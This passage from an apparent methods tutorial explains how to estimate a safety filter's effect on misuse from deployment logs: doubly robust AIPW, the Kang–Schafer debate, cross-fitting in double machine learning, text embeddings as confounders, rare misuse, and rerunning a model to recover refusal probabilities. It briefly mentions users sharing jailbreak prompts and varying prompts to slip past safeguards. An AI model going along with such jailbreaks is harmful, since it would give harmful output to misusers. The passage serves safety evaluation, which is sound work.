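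Plain weighting with the same wrong propensities would have given −0.52 points, which is closer to the truth, so adding a bad outcome model made the estimate worse. The standard error is only 0.11 points, smaller than with correct models, because it measures the noise from having a finite log and leaves out the error from having the wrong models. A developer who saw the 95% interval, −0.41 to 0.03, might conclude that a filter that halves misuse does almost nothing.

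### Can two wrong models be worse than one?

*Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) contains the best-known criticism of double robustness, a simulation designed to make both models wrong but plausible. Kang and Schafer estimated the average of an outcome that was missing for about half of each sample and had a true average of 210. Four hidden variables affected both the outcome and the chance of observing it, and the analyst saw only distorted versions of them. A regression on the distorted variables explained 81% of the variation in the outcome, and neither model showed much sign of trouble in ordinary checks.

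When the analyst got the undistorted variables for either model, the bias of AIPW all but vanished. When both models used the distorted ones, the results over 1,000 simulated samples were as follows. (The root mean squared error, or RMSE, is a measure of the typical miss that penalises large misses heavily.)

| Method, model or models wrong | Bias, n = 200 | RMSE, n = 200 | Bias, n = 1,000 | RMSE, n = 1,000 |
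|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | −0.57 | 3.26 | −0.84 | 1.72 |
| Weighting | 1.58 | 8.35 | 5.05 | 12.10 |
| AIPW | −5.12 | 12.96 | −21.03 | 157.21 |

AIPW did worst, and it got worse with more data. A few samples with very large errors inflate its RMSE, but its median error was also the largest of the three methods. With 1,000 observations, it was 5.32, compared with 2.80 for weighting and 1.15 for regression.

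Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) replied in *Comment* that the trouble came from highly variable weights, which Robins had warned about years earlier. When they reran the simulation, one unit in one sample got a weight of 17,068 when it should have had about 39, and the AIPW estimate for that sample was −2,213. They also argued that regression had performed better through luck or "cherry-picking". To test this, they swapped the data, so that the analyst saw the outcomes that had been missing and not those that had been observed. With both models wrong and 1,000 observations, regression now had a bias of 4.97, while the doubly robust estimators they tried had biases of about 3.

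Tan (2007), in *Comment*, notes that regression extrapolates into regions with little data without making the problem visible, whereas weighting reveals it through large weights.

In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) denied cherry-picking their example. They had built it to resemble a study of dieting and body mass in teenage girls, and had expected it to show the benefits of using two models. They found that regression succeeded because its overpredictions and underpredictions for the missing outcomes roughly cancelled. They agreed that doubly robust estimators work well in many situations, and added that either approach will fail in a simulation that forces the analyst to ignore clear signs of a bad fit.

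So a developer can't determine from either simulation which method would do better on a particular log. But both sides agree that a few very large weights can make an AIPW estimate unreliable, so before relying on one, it is worth checking how much of it comes from the few conversations with the largest weights.

Misuse is a yes-or-no outcome, so an estimated misuse rate above 1 must be wrong. Robins and colleagues calculated that if one person in a study of 1,000 has the outcome and an estimated propensity below 1/17,000, the simple weighted average exceeds 17, which for a filter would mean a misuse rate above 1,700%. They favour versions of the estimator that always stay within the possible range. One of these fits the outcome model with weights of 1/ê, which makes the weighted residuals sum to zero, and then averages the predictions. If the model predicts probabilities, the average must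 lie between 0 and 1. In the original simulation with both models wrong, this version reduced the mean squared error at 1,000 observations from 7,047 to 11, although plain regression had a lower error of 2.9.

### Double fragility

Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2026), in *Rescuing double robustness*, call the failure with two wrong models "double fragility", and explain it by rearranging the formula. For the misuse rate with the filter,

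AIPW estimate = regression estimate + weighting estimate − C, where C = (1/n) Σ Ti m̂1(Xi)/ê(Xi).

If the outcome model is right, C converges to the same value as the weighting estimate and cancels it, leaving the regression estimate. If the propensity model is right, C cancels the regression estimate instead, leaving the weighting estimate. If both models are wrong, C cancels neither, and the AIPW estimate can lie far outside the range between the weighting and regression estimates.

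Their remedy is to clip C. If C is below both the regression and weighting estimates, the analyst replaces it with the lower of the two, and if it is above both, with the higher. The clipped estimate always lies between the regression and weighting estimates, so it can't be further from the truth than the worse of them. It is still doubly robust. In a repeat of Kang and Schafer's simulation with 1,000 observations and both models wrong, clipping reduced the RMSE from 77.6 to 1.7, about the same as regression alone. The share of 95% intervals that contained the truth rose from 71% to 86%, still well below 95%.

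Clipping prevents very large errors, but it can make an estimate slightly less accurate. In the last row of the four-way table, the regression estimate of misuse without the filter is 2.46%, the weighting estimate is 3.36%, and C is 2.42%, just below the range between them. Clipping raises C to 2.46%, which lowers the final estimate from 3.40% to 3.36%, slightly further from the true 4.80%. Clipping both misuse rates this way shrinks the estimated effect of the filter from −0.19 to −0.14 points.

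In a finite sample, AIPW can have a much larger error when only the propensity model is correct than when only the outcome model is. Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, simulated studies of 500 people, a tenth of them treated, with a true effect of 1. When treated and untreated people were similar, the RMSE was 0.23 with only the outcome model correct and 0.43 with only the propensity model correct. When they were very different, the figures were 0.89 and 4.06. The last figure is about four times the true effect, even though the double robustness theorem still applied. Deployment logs contain far more than 500 conversations, but misuse is rare, so there may be few harmful conversations in the parts of the log where treated and untreated conversations overlap little.

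Simulations can be unrealistic, and real data with a known answer are scarce, so Chou and colleagues used a classic case, a job-training programme that a randomised experiment had found to raise yearly earnings by an average of $1,794. They replaced the experiment's control group with people from one of two general surveys, who differed greatly from the trainees. With these replacements, a naive comparison gives a loss in earnings of $15,205 or $8,498, depending on the survey. Over 20 resampled versions of the data, the package's estimates of the ATT missed the experimental figure by a median of 52% with the first survey and 19% with the second. The 52% error is large, but still a great improvement on the naive comparison, which has the wrong sign.

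### Problems a second model cannot fix

The proof above assumed that m1(X), the average among filtered conversations with covariates X, equals the average of Y(1) among all conversations with those covariates. If the log lacks a confounder, that assumption is false, and the error affects both models. *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) says that doubly robust estimation "will not improve matters" in that case. In the mislabelled version of the two-type example, AIPW would return −1.2 points instead of −2.4 even if an analyst estimated e(x), m1(x) and m0(x) perfectly for the labels in the log.

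The second model also doesn't help where there are no data. Suppose the developer had applied the filter to all 20,000 high-risk conversations. There would then be no unfiltered high-risk conversations, and so no residuals with which to correct m̂0 for that group. A model that predicts 20% misuse for them without the filter gives an ATE of −2.4 points, and one that predicts 5% gives +0.6. The log contains no evidence for choosing between them. Trimming, which drops such conversations from the analysis, avoids the guess by changing the estimand.

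Interference between conversations distorts the outcomes in the log. When blocked users succeed in conversations that the filter doesn't cover, the log records their misuse under the no-filter condition, so AIPW counts misuse that the filter only moved as prevented.

A badly measured outcome can mislead in the same way, as Musambi and Fokoué found when they compared health zones that gave the schistosomiasis drug alone with zones that gave it together with a drug for intestinal worms. By AIPW, combined delivery seemed to raise the share of targeted children who got treatment by 17.4 percentage points. But zones that gave the drug alone typically set their target at twice the number of children who needed treatment, while zones with combined delivery typically set it at the number in need. Measured against the number in need, the difference was 0.9 points. In simulations, they tried several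 more robust outcome models, but none removed this kind of error because each model learned to predict the distorted figure. A grader that judged filtered conversations more leniently than unfiltered ones would distort an estimate of misuse in the same way.

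## Cross-fitting and learning from prompts as text

The formulas for the bias of AIPW treat ê, m̂1 and m̂0 as given functions, but an analyst has to learn all three from the log. Because prompts are text, the analyst needs flexible learners such as neural networks or boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees). Even when these learners predict well, they make two kinds of error that can ruin an estimate of a filter's effect. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, showed how to limit both errors. Their method, double machine learning (DML), combines an error-insensitive score such as AIPW with cross-fitting, which means making the predictions for each conversation with models trained only on other conversations.

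### Regularisation bias

A neural network has enough parameters to fit the random noise in a log. To prevent this, training methods use regularisation, which usually keeps predictions closer to the average than the raw data suggest. This makes predictions more accurate overall but wrong in a consistent direction for unusual conversations, and a larger log doesn't average out that error.

Suppose a learner in the two-type example underestimates misuse in high-risk conversations, predicting 8% instead of 10% with the filter and 15% instead of 20% without it. It also estimates their propensity as 0.70 instead of 0.75. Its estimates for low-risk conversations are all correct, and the true ATE is −2.40 points.

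| Estimated ATE (points) | Regression | Weighting | AIPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| With these errors | −1.80 | −1.59 | −2.20 |
| With every error halved | −2.10 | −1.97 | −2.35 |

Halving the learner's errors roughly halves the bias of the regression and weighting estimates, but it cuts the bias of AIPW to about a quarter, from 0.20 points to 0.05, because that bias is a product of the errors in the outcome and propensity models.

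Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, write this bias as

−λ² E[Δα Δm],

where λ scales the size of both models' errors, Δm is the error in the outcome model and Δα is the error in the inverse probability weight (which has a minus sign for conversations without the filter). Since λ enters only as a square, the slope of the bias is zero at λ = 0, where both models are perfect, and small errors barely move the estimate. Scores with this property are called Neyman-orthogonal, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the idea in 1959. The biases of regression and weighting are proportional to λ itself, so neither score is orthogonal.

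### Overfitting bias

The other kind of error arises when a model predicts the outcome of a conversation in its own training data. Because the model was fitted to that outcome, the residual Yi − m̂1(Xi) is too small. In the extreme case, the model memorises the log, every residual is zero, and AIPW makes no correction.

Even slight memorisation of outcomes can bias the effect estimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues built a learner whose predictions move from the true value towards the observed outcome by a fraction 1/N^(1/2 − ε), where N is the number of records and ε is a small number. With a million records and ε = 0.1, the predictions move only 1/251 of the way, so they are nearly perfect. Yet the bias in the final estimate grows relative to the standard error as N increases. The bias disappeared when they trained the learner on half of the data, estimated the effect on the other half, then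 swapped the halves and averaged the results.

Ahrens and colleagues measured both problems in simulations based on 9,915 real households. The treatment was eligibility for a retirement savings plan, the outcome was the household's financial assets, and the true effect was about $6,889. They used random forests (averages of many decision trees) for every method and simulated the data 10,000 times.

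| Score | Cross-fitting | Average bias | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW | Yes | $47 | 94.5% |
| AIPW | No | $142 | 91.1% |
| Regression | Yes | $595 | 83.4% |
| Regression | No | $644 | 81.5% |
| Weighting | Yes | $756 | 85.1% |
| Weighting | No | $747 | 85.3% |

Cross-fitting did little for the two scores that aren't orthogonal. The figures for regression and weighting are also too favorable, because their intervals used the true spread of the estimates across simulations, which a real analyst wouldn't know. In another simulation, built to isolate overfitting, the intervals from boosted trees missed the true value in all 1,000 simulated datasets without cross-fitting, while 96% contained it with cross-fitting.

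### The procedure step by step

For a log of conversations with and without a new filter, DML works as follows.

1. Divide the log at random into K parts of about equal size, called folds.
2. Set aside the first fold. On the remaining folds, train ê to predict which conversations had the filter, m̂1 to predict misuse among those that did, and m̂0 to predict misuse among those that didn't.
3. Use these three models to predict every conversation in the fold that was set aside.
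4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds, training new models each time.
5. Compute the AIPW score ψi of every conversation from its out-of-fold predictions. The average score is the estimate, and the spread of the scores gives the standard error as before.

All learning from outcomes or treatments has to happen inside step 2, including the choice of settings and any fine-tuning (further training) of the network that computes the embeddings. When Ahrens and colleagues used a language model to represent job advertisements, they fine-tuned it separately for each fold. The same precaution applies to a moderation score. If the developer trained its moderation classifier on labelled conversations from the same log, a conversation's outcome can affect its score and, through the score, the prediction of that same outcome.

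Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds worked better than two, probably because each model then trains on more data. With 1,000 harmful conversations in a log, two folds leave 500 for training and five leave 800.

The random division adds some noise of its own. Ahrens and colleagues applied DML to a survey of 656 households to estimate how much a hospital stay raises medical spending. For one group, five different divisions gave estimates from $3,204 to $3,486, a range of about 30% of the standard error. They recommend repeating the whole procedure several times and reporting the median estimate, with

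SE = √ median{ SE_s² + (τ̂_s − τ̂_median)² },

where s numbers the repetitions. If the estimates differ greatly between divisions, the learners may be unstable or a few conversations may dominate the result.

### Why one user's conversations must share a fold

Cross-fitting works only if the conversations in one fold are independent of those in the others, and conversations from the same user aren't. Someone who sends the same request in ten conversations will usually get similar results each time. Random assignment to five folds would put all ten in the same fold only about once in two million times, so the model would almost always train on near-copies of the conversations it predicts. This brings back the overfitting that cross-fitting should remove.

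The damage is worse when the developer switches the filter on for whole accounts. All of an account's conversations then have the same treatment, and a flexible propensity model can recognise the account from its topics and style. It learns that this account had the filter and predicts a propensity close to 1, even if similar accounts had only a 25% chance of getting it. For accounts without the filter, it predicts a propensity close to 0. With ê at these extremes, the AIPW estimate of misuse with the filter becomes

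(1/n) Σ [Ti Yi + (1 − Ti) m̂1(Xi)],

which is the observed outcome where there is one and the outcome model's prediction everywhere else. The propensity model no longer corrects anything. In the two-type example with a constant outcome model, the estimate would return to the naive +2.11 points. The analyst might also conclude from the extreme propensities that similar prompts were never handled both ways, when in fact they were.

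Copies of a prompt cause the same problem across users when they come from a common source. When someone posts a working jailbreak (a prompt written to bypass a model's safeguards) on a forum, many people paste it in over the next few days, against the same version of the model, and their attempts tend to succeed or fail together. These near-duplicates belong in one fold, along with all other conversations of the users who sent them. But linking all users who typed "hello" would put most of the log into a single fold, so the analyst should link users only through prompts long or distinctive enough to suggest copying.

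Ahrens and colleagues did something similar with their job advertisements, keeping all of one recruiter's jobs in the same fold and clustering the standard errors by recruiter. Leakage between folds is hard to spot afterwards because it also inflates the models' out-of-fold accuracy. In a log without account identifiers, the analyst can group near-duplicate prompts but can't group prompts by user.

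### How accurate the models have to be

Cross-fitting removes the overfitting bias, but the product of the two models' errors remains. Measure each model's error by its root mean square over the log. The bias in the estimated misuse rate with the filter is then at most

(error of ê) × (error of m̂1) / (smallest ê).

The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Confidence intervals are right in large samples only if the bias becomes negligible compared with the standard error, so the product of the errors must shrink faster than 1/√n. This holds, for example, if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). For a million conversations, 1/√n is 0.001 and n^(−1/4) is about 0.03.

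If one model converges quickly, the other can converge more slowly. For example, if the propensity error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3), the outcome error only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/6). Chernozhukov and colleagues show that if the developer assigned the filter at random, and so knows the propensities exactly, the outcome models need only converge to the truth, however slowly.

The requirement that errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4) is hard to meet for text. Suppose we know only that a function of d variables is Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs. The best error rate that any method can then guarantee is n^(−1/(2 + d)), according to *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler, 2025). For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the rate is n^(−1/1026), so a million conversations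 reduce the guaranteed error by about 1%, and halving it would take roughly 10^309 conversations. Ahrens and colleagues likewise conclude that no known method reaches n^(−1/4) for a high-dimensional function without some simplifying structure.

Whether DML works on prompts depends on how simple the true propensity and misuse functions are. The analyst has to assume some kind of simplicity and choose learners that can exploit it.

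### When an embedding can replace the prompt

Researchers adjusted for text long before they had language models to embed it. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) lists 13 applications, of which seven used counts of words or short phrases and only two used neural-network representations. One application, which resembles the study of filters, examined how censorship of posts on the Chinese network Weibo affected users' later posting, with the content of the posts as the confounder. Keith and colleagues warned that it was unclear how much such estimates depend on the chosen representation. *DoubleLingo* (2024) used language models as the propensity and outcome models within DML. This reduced the relative error of the estimated effect by 10.4% compared with earlier methods, on what Veljanovski and Wood-Doughty considered the best available test dataset.

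An embedding always discards something, and Schulte and colleagues set out what it has to keep. Let W be the full text and Z its embedding, computed by a network that other people trained on other data. They use three conditions, from weakest to strongest:

- The embedding is *valid* if E[E[Y | T = t, Z]] = E[E[Y | T = t, W]] for t = 0 and t = 1. Predictions from the embedding may be wrong for individual prompts, but they must average out to the right misuse rate.
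- It is *outcome-mean sufficient* if E[Y | T = t, Z] = E[Y | T = t, W] for practically every prompt.
- It is *outcome-distribution sufficient* if, given the treatment and the embedding, the full text has no further relation to the outcome.

Validity is necessary and sufficient for the ATE, provided that adjusting for the full text would have been enough. Suppose an embedding gives the same numbers to requests about two chemicals, one dangerous and one harmless. It isn't outcome-mean sufficient, since misuse differs between the two, but it can still be valid if the filter covered requests about both equally often. If the developer had instead turned the filter on mainly for accounts that asked about the dangerous chemical, the embedding would leave out a confounder and bias the estimate, as mistaken risk labels do.

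An outcome model can predict well on average from an embedding that has lost a detail that affected coverage, so its accuracy doesn't show that the embedding is sufficient to adjust for confounding. A partial check is to add features the embedding might miss, such as keyword matches or scores from the developer's own classifiers, and see whether the estimate changes.

### What rotation does to an embedding

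Learning can be very fast under either of two common assumptions. One is sparsity, which means that only a few of the 1,024 numbers matter. The lasso, a linear regression that sets most of its coefficients to zero, relies on this assumption. The other is additivity, which means that the combined effect of the numbers is the sum of their separate effects. Schulte and colleagues argue that neither assumption is plausible for embeddings.

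Their reason is that the individual numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning. The network's next layer multiplies the embedding by a matrix of weights, so rotating the embedding and applying the reverse rotation to the weights leaves the output unchanged. Training could just as well have produced any of these rotated versions. If misuse depends only on whether the first number exceeds some threshold, a decision tree can capture that with a single split. If the first two axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the threshold becomes a diagonal line. A tree splits on one number at a time, so it can only approximate that line with a staircase of splits. Schulte and colleagues prove that after almost any rotation, a sparse linear function is no longer sparse and a non-linear additive function is no longer additive.

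Smoothness and intrinsic dimension do survive rotation. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the embeddings really vary. If the embeddings lie on a curved 12-dimensional surface inside the 1,024-dimensional space, they still do after a rotation. The table gives the best rates under different assumptions, ignoring constant factors. Smoothness s means that the function has s bounded, continuous derivatives, and a Lipschitz function counts as s = 1.

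| Assumption | Error rate | For a million conversations | Survives rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, 1,024 dimensions | n^(−1/1026) | 0.99 | Yes |
| Lipschitz, intrinsic dimension 12 | n^(−1/14) | 0.37 | Yes |
| Smoothness 6, intrinsic dimension 12 | n^(−1/4) | 0.03 | Yes |
| Additive, each part with smoothness 2 | n^(−2/5) | 0.004 | No |
| Linear in 20 of the 1,024 numbers | √(20 log(1024/20)/n) | 0.009 | No |

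Schulte and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of roughly 12 for embeddings of chest X-rays. The dimension could well be higher for a chat log, since prompts cover far more subjects. With smoothness s and dimension d, the error rate n^(−s/(2s + d)) is faster than n^(−1/4) only if s is more than half of d. Even with 12 dimensions, both functions therefore need a smoothness above 6.

To get by with less, Schulte and colleagues add another assumption, that the function is built in layers from simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. They prove that suitably sized neural networks can learn such a function at a rate set by its worst piece, which is the one with the lowest ratio of smoothness s to number of inputs p. DML then gives valid confidence intervals if

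(worst s/p in the outcome model) × (worst s/p in the propensity model) > 1/4.

This is the product condition in another form. The two errors shrink like n^(−1/(2 + a)) and n^(−1/(2 + b)), where a and b are the largest values of p/s in the two models, so their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) exactly when ab < 4. If the two models are equally hard to learn, each piece's number of inputs must be less than twice its degree of smoothness.

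The smoothness requirement is hardest to meet for the first piece. This piece extracts the relevant features from the whole 12-dimensional surface, so it has 12 inputs and still needs a smoothness above 6. The later pieces have two or three inputs each and need far less. The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest possible training error, which ordinary training may not do.

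Smoothness is a doubtful assumption for misuse rates where it matters most. Attackers try many variations of a prompt, hoping that changing a few characters will make the model give a harmful answer. If such small changes can work, the misuse rate jumps between prompts whose embeddings are almost identical, and no smooth function describes it well.

### Tests with film reviews and X-rays

Schulte and colleagues tested these ideas on real texts and images with simulated treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effect, which was always 2. The texts were film reviews from IMDb, each represented by 768 numbers from the language model BERT. The images were chest X-rays of 3,769 children, each represented by 1,024 numbers from a network trained on other X-rays.

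In the simplest design, the confounder was a single label. Positive reviews had a 70% chance of treatment and negative ones 30%, and a positive label also lowered the outcome. The X-ray design was the same, with pneumonia as the label. The estimators used only the embedding. A naive comparison and a regression-only method both gave estimates that were far too low, whichever learner the regression used. DML also failed with the lasso and with random forests. With ordinary linear and logistic regression, which don't push coefficients to zero, DML was close to the truth and its intervals were reliable.

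Plain linear models probably succeeded partly because of the experiment's design. Whether a review is positive is one of the main things its embedding represents, and a linear function of the embedding recovers it quite well. So Schulte and colleagues made the confounding more complicated. They trained a second network to compress each embedding into five numbers and used those numbers to determine treatment and outcome. Random forests failed again. Neural networks came much closer, both in DML and in the regression-only method, but only DML's confidence intervals were wide enough to trust.

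In a third design, treatment and outcome depended on the product of all 1,024 numbers in the X-ray embedding. Every estimator was badly biased, including DML with neural networks. This function has none of the structure that the theorem requires, and using a larger network wouldn't change that.

They also compared the pre-trained embedding with networks trained from scratch on the X-rays. DML with the pre-trained embedding was unbiased on a sample of 500 images, while DML with the networks trained from scratch was strongly biased even with all 3,769. Developers have an advantage because they already own networks trained on enormous amounts of text.

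These experiments are small. The main comparisons used two folds, 1,000 or 4,000 reviews, and five simulation runs each. Instead of the AIPW score, the simulations used a related method that predicts treatment and outcome from the embedding, then regresses the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. That method suits an effect that is the same for everyone, but a filter's effect varies with risk. In the neural-network tests, only the outcome model was a neural network, and logistic regression estimated the propensity. The outcome was also a continuous quantity that every unit had, which is much easier to learn than rare misuse.

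### Trees or neural networks?

Dawoud and El-Shamy (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, used a simulated labour market and reached a similar conclusion about trees. They generated 2,000 freelancers whose hidden ability and motivation influenced both whether they completed a training course and what they earned. The true effect of the course on earnings was $557 a month. Each freelancer also had a written profile, which the analyst could embed.

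| Method | Estimated effect | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Naive comparison | $1,156 | +108% |
| DML without the text | $866 | +55% |
| DML with the text, boosted trees | $690 | +24% |
| DML with the text, standard neural network | $615 | +10% |

Over ten random seeds, average bias was 23% and 17% for two kinds of boosted trees and 8% for the neural network, whose estimates varied more. A smaller network got within 1% of the truth, but Dawoud and El-Shamy acknowledge that they chose it by comparing several networks with the known answer, which no developer can do with a real log.

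The profiles also came from templates, which made them far more regular than anything people write. The templates depended only on ability and not on motivation. Unless the other records captured motivation, even a perfect learner should have left some bias, so the near-perfect result may partly reflect errors that cancelled out.

Evidence from real text suggests the opposite. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed 258,352 jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to estimate how pay affects the time it takes to fill a job. They gave 12 learners the same inputs, a language model's embedding of each advertisement plus hand-made features such as the time allowed for the task. The estimates ranged from −3.9 to 2.1. Boosted trees explained about 86% of the out-of-fold variation in the outcome and gave estimates between −0.04 and −0.06. The three neural networks explained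 less than 4%, and two of them produced the highest and lowest estimates.

Those neural networks predicted the outcome worse than the better linear methods, so they may have been poorly trained. The hand-made features may also have helped the trees, since rotation is not a problem for a column such as the time allowed. Chat logs contain both an embedding and ordinary columns such as account age and country. Kireyev's study of refusals used boosted trees on such a mixture.

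The rotation argument is a good reason to include neural networks and plain linear models among the candidates, but it doesn't justify leaving out trees. Ahrens and colleagues recommend trying a varied set of learners and comparing their out-of-fold accuracy, separately for treatment and outcome. An analyst can also stack the learners, averaging their predictions with weights that minimise out-of-fold error. On the Mechanical Turk data, stacking put nearly all the weight on boosted trees and gave an estimate of −0.054, with a standard error of 0.020. If learners with similar accuracy give very different estimates of a filter's effect, the developer shouldn't trust any single estimate.

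### Rare misuse

A log of a million conversations with a misuse rate of 0.1% contains only 1,000 harmful ones. That is few to learn from when each prompt has 1,024 coordinates, and the analyst has to divide them between two outcome models. Suppose 10,000 of the conversations are risky, 10% of those are harmful, and none of the rest are. If the filter covers 80% of the risky conversations and half of the others, and has no effect, then 800 harmful conversations have the filter and 200 don't. With five folds, each fit of m̂0 uses about 160 examples of misuse, perhaps from only a few dozen people.

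Ordinary measures of accuracy are misleading here. A model that always predicts "harmless" is right in 99.9% of cases. Even a perfect outcome model would explain only about 10% of the variation in the outcome, because nothing in the log determines which risky conversations turn out harmful. An analyst should therefore compare learners with each other, not with the 86% that boosted trees reached for job advertisements.

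Treating the n^(−1/4) benchmark as a pass mark is just as misleading. Suppose the filter does nothing and the learners miss the risky group entirely. The propensity model predicts 0.5 for every conversation, and each outcome model predicts its group's average, 0.159% with the filter and 0.040% without. The root-mean-square error is 0.03 for the propensity model and 0.01 for each outcome model, both below the 0.032 that n^(−1/4) gives for a million conversations. But the estimated effect is +0.12 percentage points, with a standard error of only 0.006 points, so the filter appears to quadruple misuse. The rate condition describes how quickly errors must shrink as a log grows, and errors that are small on a scale from 0 to 1 can still be larger than the whole misuse rate.

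More ordinary traffic does little to fix this, because the outcome models lack examples of misuse. A moderation score can help, because a classifier trained on many labelled harmful prompts from elsewhere has learned much of what distinguishes them from harmless ones. The analyst can also train on all the harmful conversations and a random 1% of the harmless ones, which takes much less compute and loses little information. The predicted misuse rate then averages about 9% instead of 0.1%, so the analyst has to divide the predicted odds by 100 before computing the doubly robust scores.

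## Whether the log records what drove the deployment choice

The third premise, unconfoundedness, requires the log to contain every confounder, because even well-trained models can't make up for a missing one. An analyst can't confirm this from the log alone, but can find out how the safeguard was assigned to conversations and then check whether the log contains everything that influenced the assignment.

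### Four ways to assign a safeguard

The simplest case is an automated filter that reads the prompt. Its decision depends only on its input, so if the log records that exact input and the filter's version and threshold, hidden traits of the user can affect treatment only through the recorded input. But unless the rule has a random element, there is no overlap, because identical inputs always get the same decision and the propensity score e(x) is therefore 0 or 1.

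Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Kireyev treats this as a natural experiment on refusals. The random draw doesn't depend on who is asking, but the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, might. WildChat used a temperature of 1.0 in at least 99.6% of conversations. The LMSYS site had a default of 0.7, but users could change it. If users trying to jailbreak the model changed the temperature, and this affected how often it refused, the unrecorded temperature would be a confounder.

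In a staged rollout, the developer turns the safeguard on for some accounts or regions before others. If the developer randomizes the order, the propensities are known. But often staff choose the order or customers volunteer, so the first accounts differ from the rest. Chou and colleagues faced this bias at Netflix when estimating how a new type of entertainment affects whether members keep subscribing. Its first users were probably heavier viewers or strong fans. An ordinary regression with controls gave an effect four times as large as the AIPW estimate, which excluded members who were very likely or very unlikely to try it. Nobody ran a trial, so the true effect is unknown.

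Finally, a developer may switch a filter on for everyone after an incident, so that treated and control conversations come from different dates.

| Assignment | What the log must contain | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Filter reads the prompt | Exact input, filter version, score, threshold | Little or no overlap |
| Model sometimes refuses | Full context, hidden instructions, model version, sampling settings | The analyst's embedding omits something the model saw |
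| Staged rollout | Assignment rule, eligible accounts, account data from the day of assignment, exceptions | Staff had reasons they didn't record |
| Everyone after an incident | A long history of misuse rates, dates of all other changes and bans, a group without the change | Misuse changes over time anyway |

### Rerunning the system that made the choice

The best argument for trusting a developer's logs is that the developer wrote the assignment rule and may still have the system that applied it, whereas medical researchers have to guess why a doctor chose a treatment. Suppose the rule turns a filter on for every account with a risk score above 0.7 and for a random 10% of the others. The propensity is then 1 for the first group and 0.1 for the second, with no need to train a model to estimate it.

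Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, extend this argument to chatbots. They point out that any system that picks its output partly at random runs a tiny experiment on each user. To use these experiments, the developer records another output the user could have seen, along with its probability relative to the one shown. If the system never recorded the probabilities, the analyst can rerun it on the logged prompt to get them.

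Let e be the probability that the model refuses a given input. The model refuses if a random draw between 0 and 1 falls below e. A user's intentions affect what they type, and therefore e, but they can't affect the draw. So among inputs with the same e, whether the model refuses is independent of the potential outcomes, even if the log records nothing else about the user.

One rerun per prompt is enough for a simple estimate. If the model refuses a prompt with probability e, the probability that the logged response is a refusal and the rerun is an answer is e(1 − e), and the reverse has the same probability. When the two responses differ, the user was therefore equally likely to get either one, so the analyst can compare later misuse between users who got the refusal and users who got the answer. This comparison gives the most weight to prompts that the model refuses about half the time,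 and none to prompts that it always or never refuses.

Other averages, such as the ATE over all prompts with some overlap, require the weights 1/e and 1/(1 − e). The share of refusals in a fixed number of reruns is an unbiased estimate of e, but its inverse isn't an unbiased estimate of 1/e. Athey and colleagues therefore rerun each prompt until the logged outcome has occurred r times. If that takes N reruns, N/r is an unbiased estimate of the weight. When the logged outcome is a refusal with probability 0.1 and r = 5, this takes 50 reruns on average. They drop units with extreme probabilities, which would need far more reruns.

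With weights like these, the estimate no longer depends on how well a model can learn the propensity from 1,024 numbers, and the outcome models only make the estimate more precise.

The reruns have to use the same model version, prompt and temperature as the original, which can be checked against the log. The deployed model should have refused about 30% of the logged prompts that reruns refuse 30% of the time. If it refused 45% of them, the rerun system differs from the one users had.

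### What a rerun leaves out

In production, the "prompt" includes everything the system used, such as hidden instructions, earlier turns, search results, stored memories about the user and any risk signals attached to the account. If the log is missing any of these, the rerun estimates the wrong propensity.

The calibration check can miss a factor that influenced refusals but is absent from the log. Suppose the live system refuses flagged accounts more often, but the log lacks the flag, so the rerun uses an average level of risk. Take 1,000 conversations whose first prompt the rerun refuses 30% of the time. The live system refused 60% of the 250 from flagged accounts and 20% of the other 750, which is also 30% overall, so the check passes. Suppose also that refusing the first prompt has no effect on what happens later, and that 20% of conversations from flagged accounts and 4% of the rest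 eventually produce a harmful output. Of the 300 refused conversations, half come from flagged accounts and 36 turn out harmful (12%). Of the 700 answered ones, only 100 come from flagged accounts and 44 turn out harmful (6.3%). Refusals that have no effect therefore appear to nearly double the rate of harmful outputs. Checking calibration separately for flagged and unflagged accounts would reveal the problem, but only if the log has the flag.

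Human reviewers' decisions are harder to account for because they can't be rerun. A reviewer who moves an account to a stricter filter after reading its history is responding to signs of intent, which also predict later misuse. The log would need to include what the reviewer saw, and even then two reviewers might disagree for reasons neither wrote down. An analyst may do better to exclude accounts that reviewers moved and state that the estimate doesn't cover them.

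Most analysts will adjust for an embedding rather than rerun millions of prompts. According to Kireyev, this can fail if the model reacts to a feature of style that the embedding doesn't capture, or if the embedding misses signs of a jailbreak. Either missing feature could be related to what the user does next.

A test by Athey and colleagues checks whether the features of an item that a user didn't see predict the user's behaviour after adjustment. The unseen item can't have affected the user, so if its features do predict behaviour, the adjustment has missed something. For refusals, the analyst could rerun a few thousand prompts and test whether a refusal in the rerun predicts later misuse, given the embedding and the response the user got. Suppose the embedding misses a jailbreak phrase that makes refusals rarer and that determined users favour. Prompts with the phrase would then have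 fewer refusals in the rerun and more misuse afterwards. The test can't detect that the adjustment omits an account signal if the rerun omits it too.

### A filter tightened at the peak

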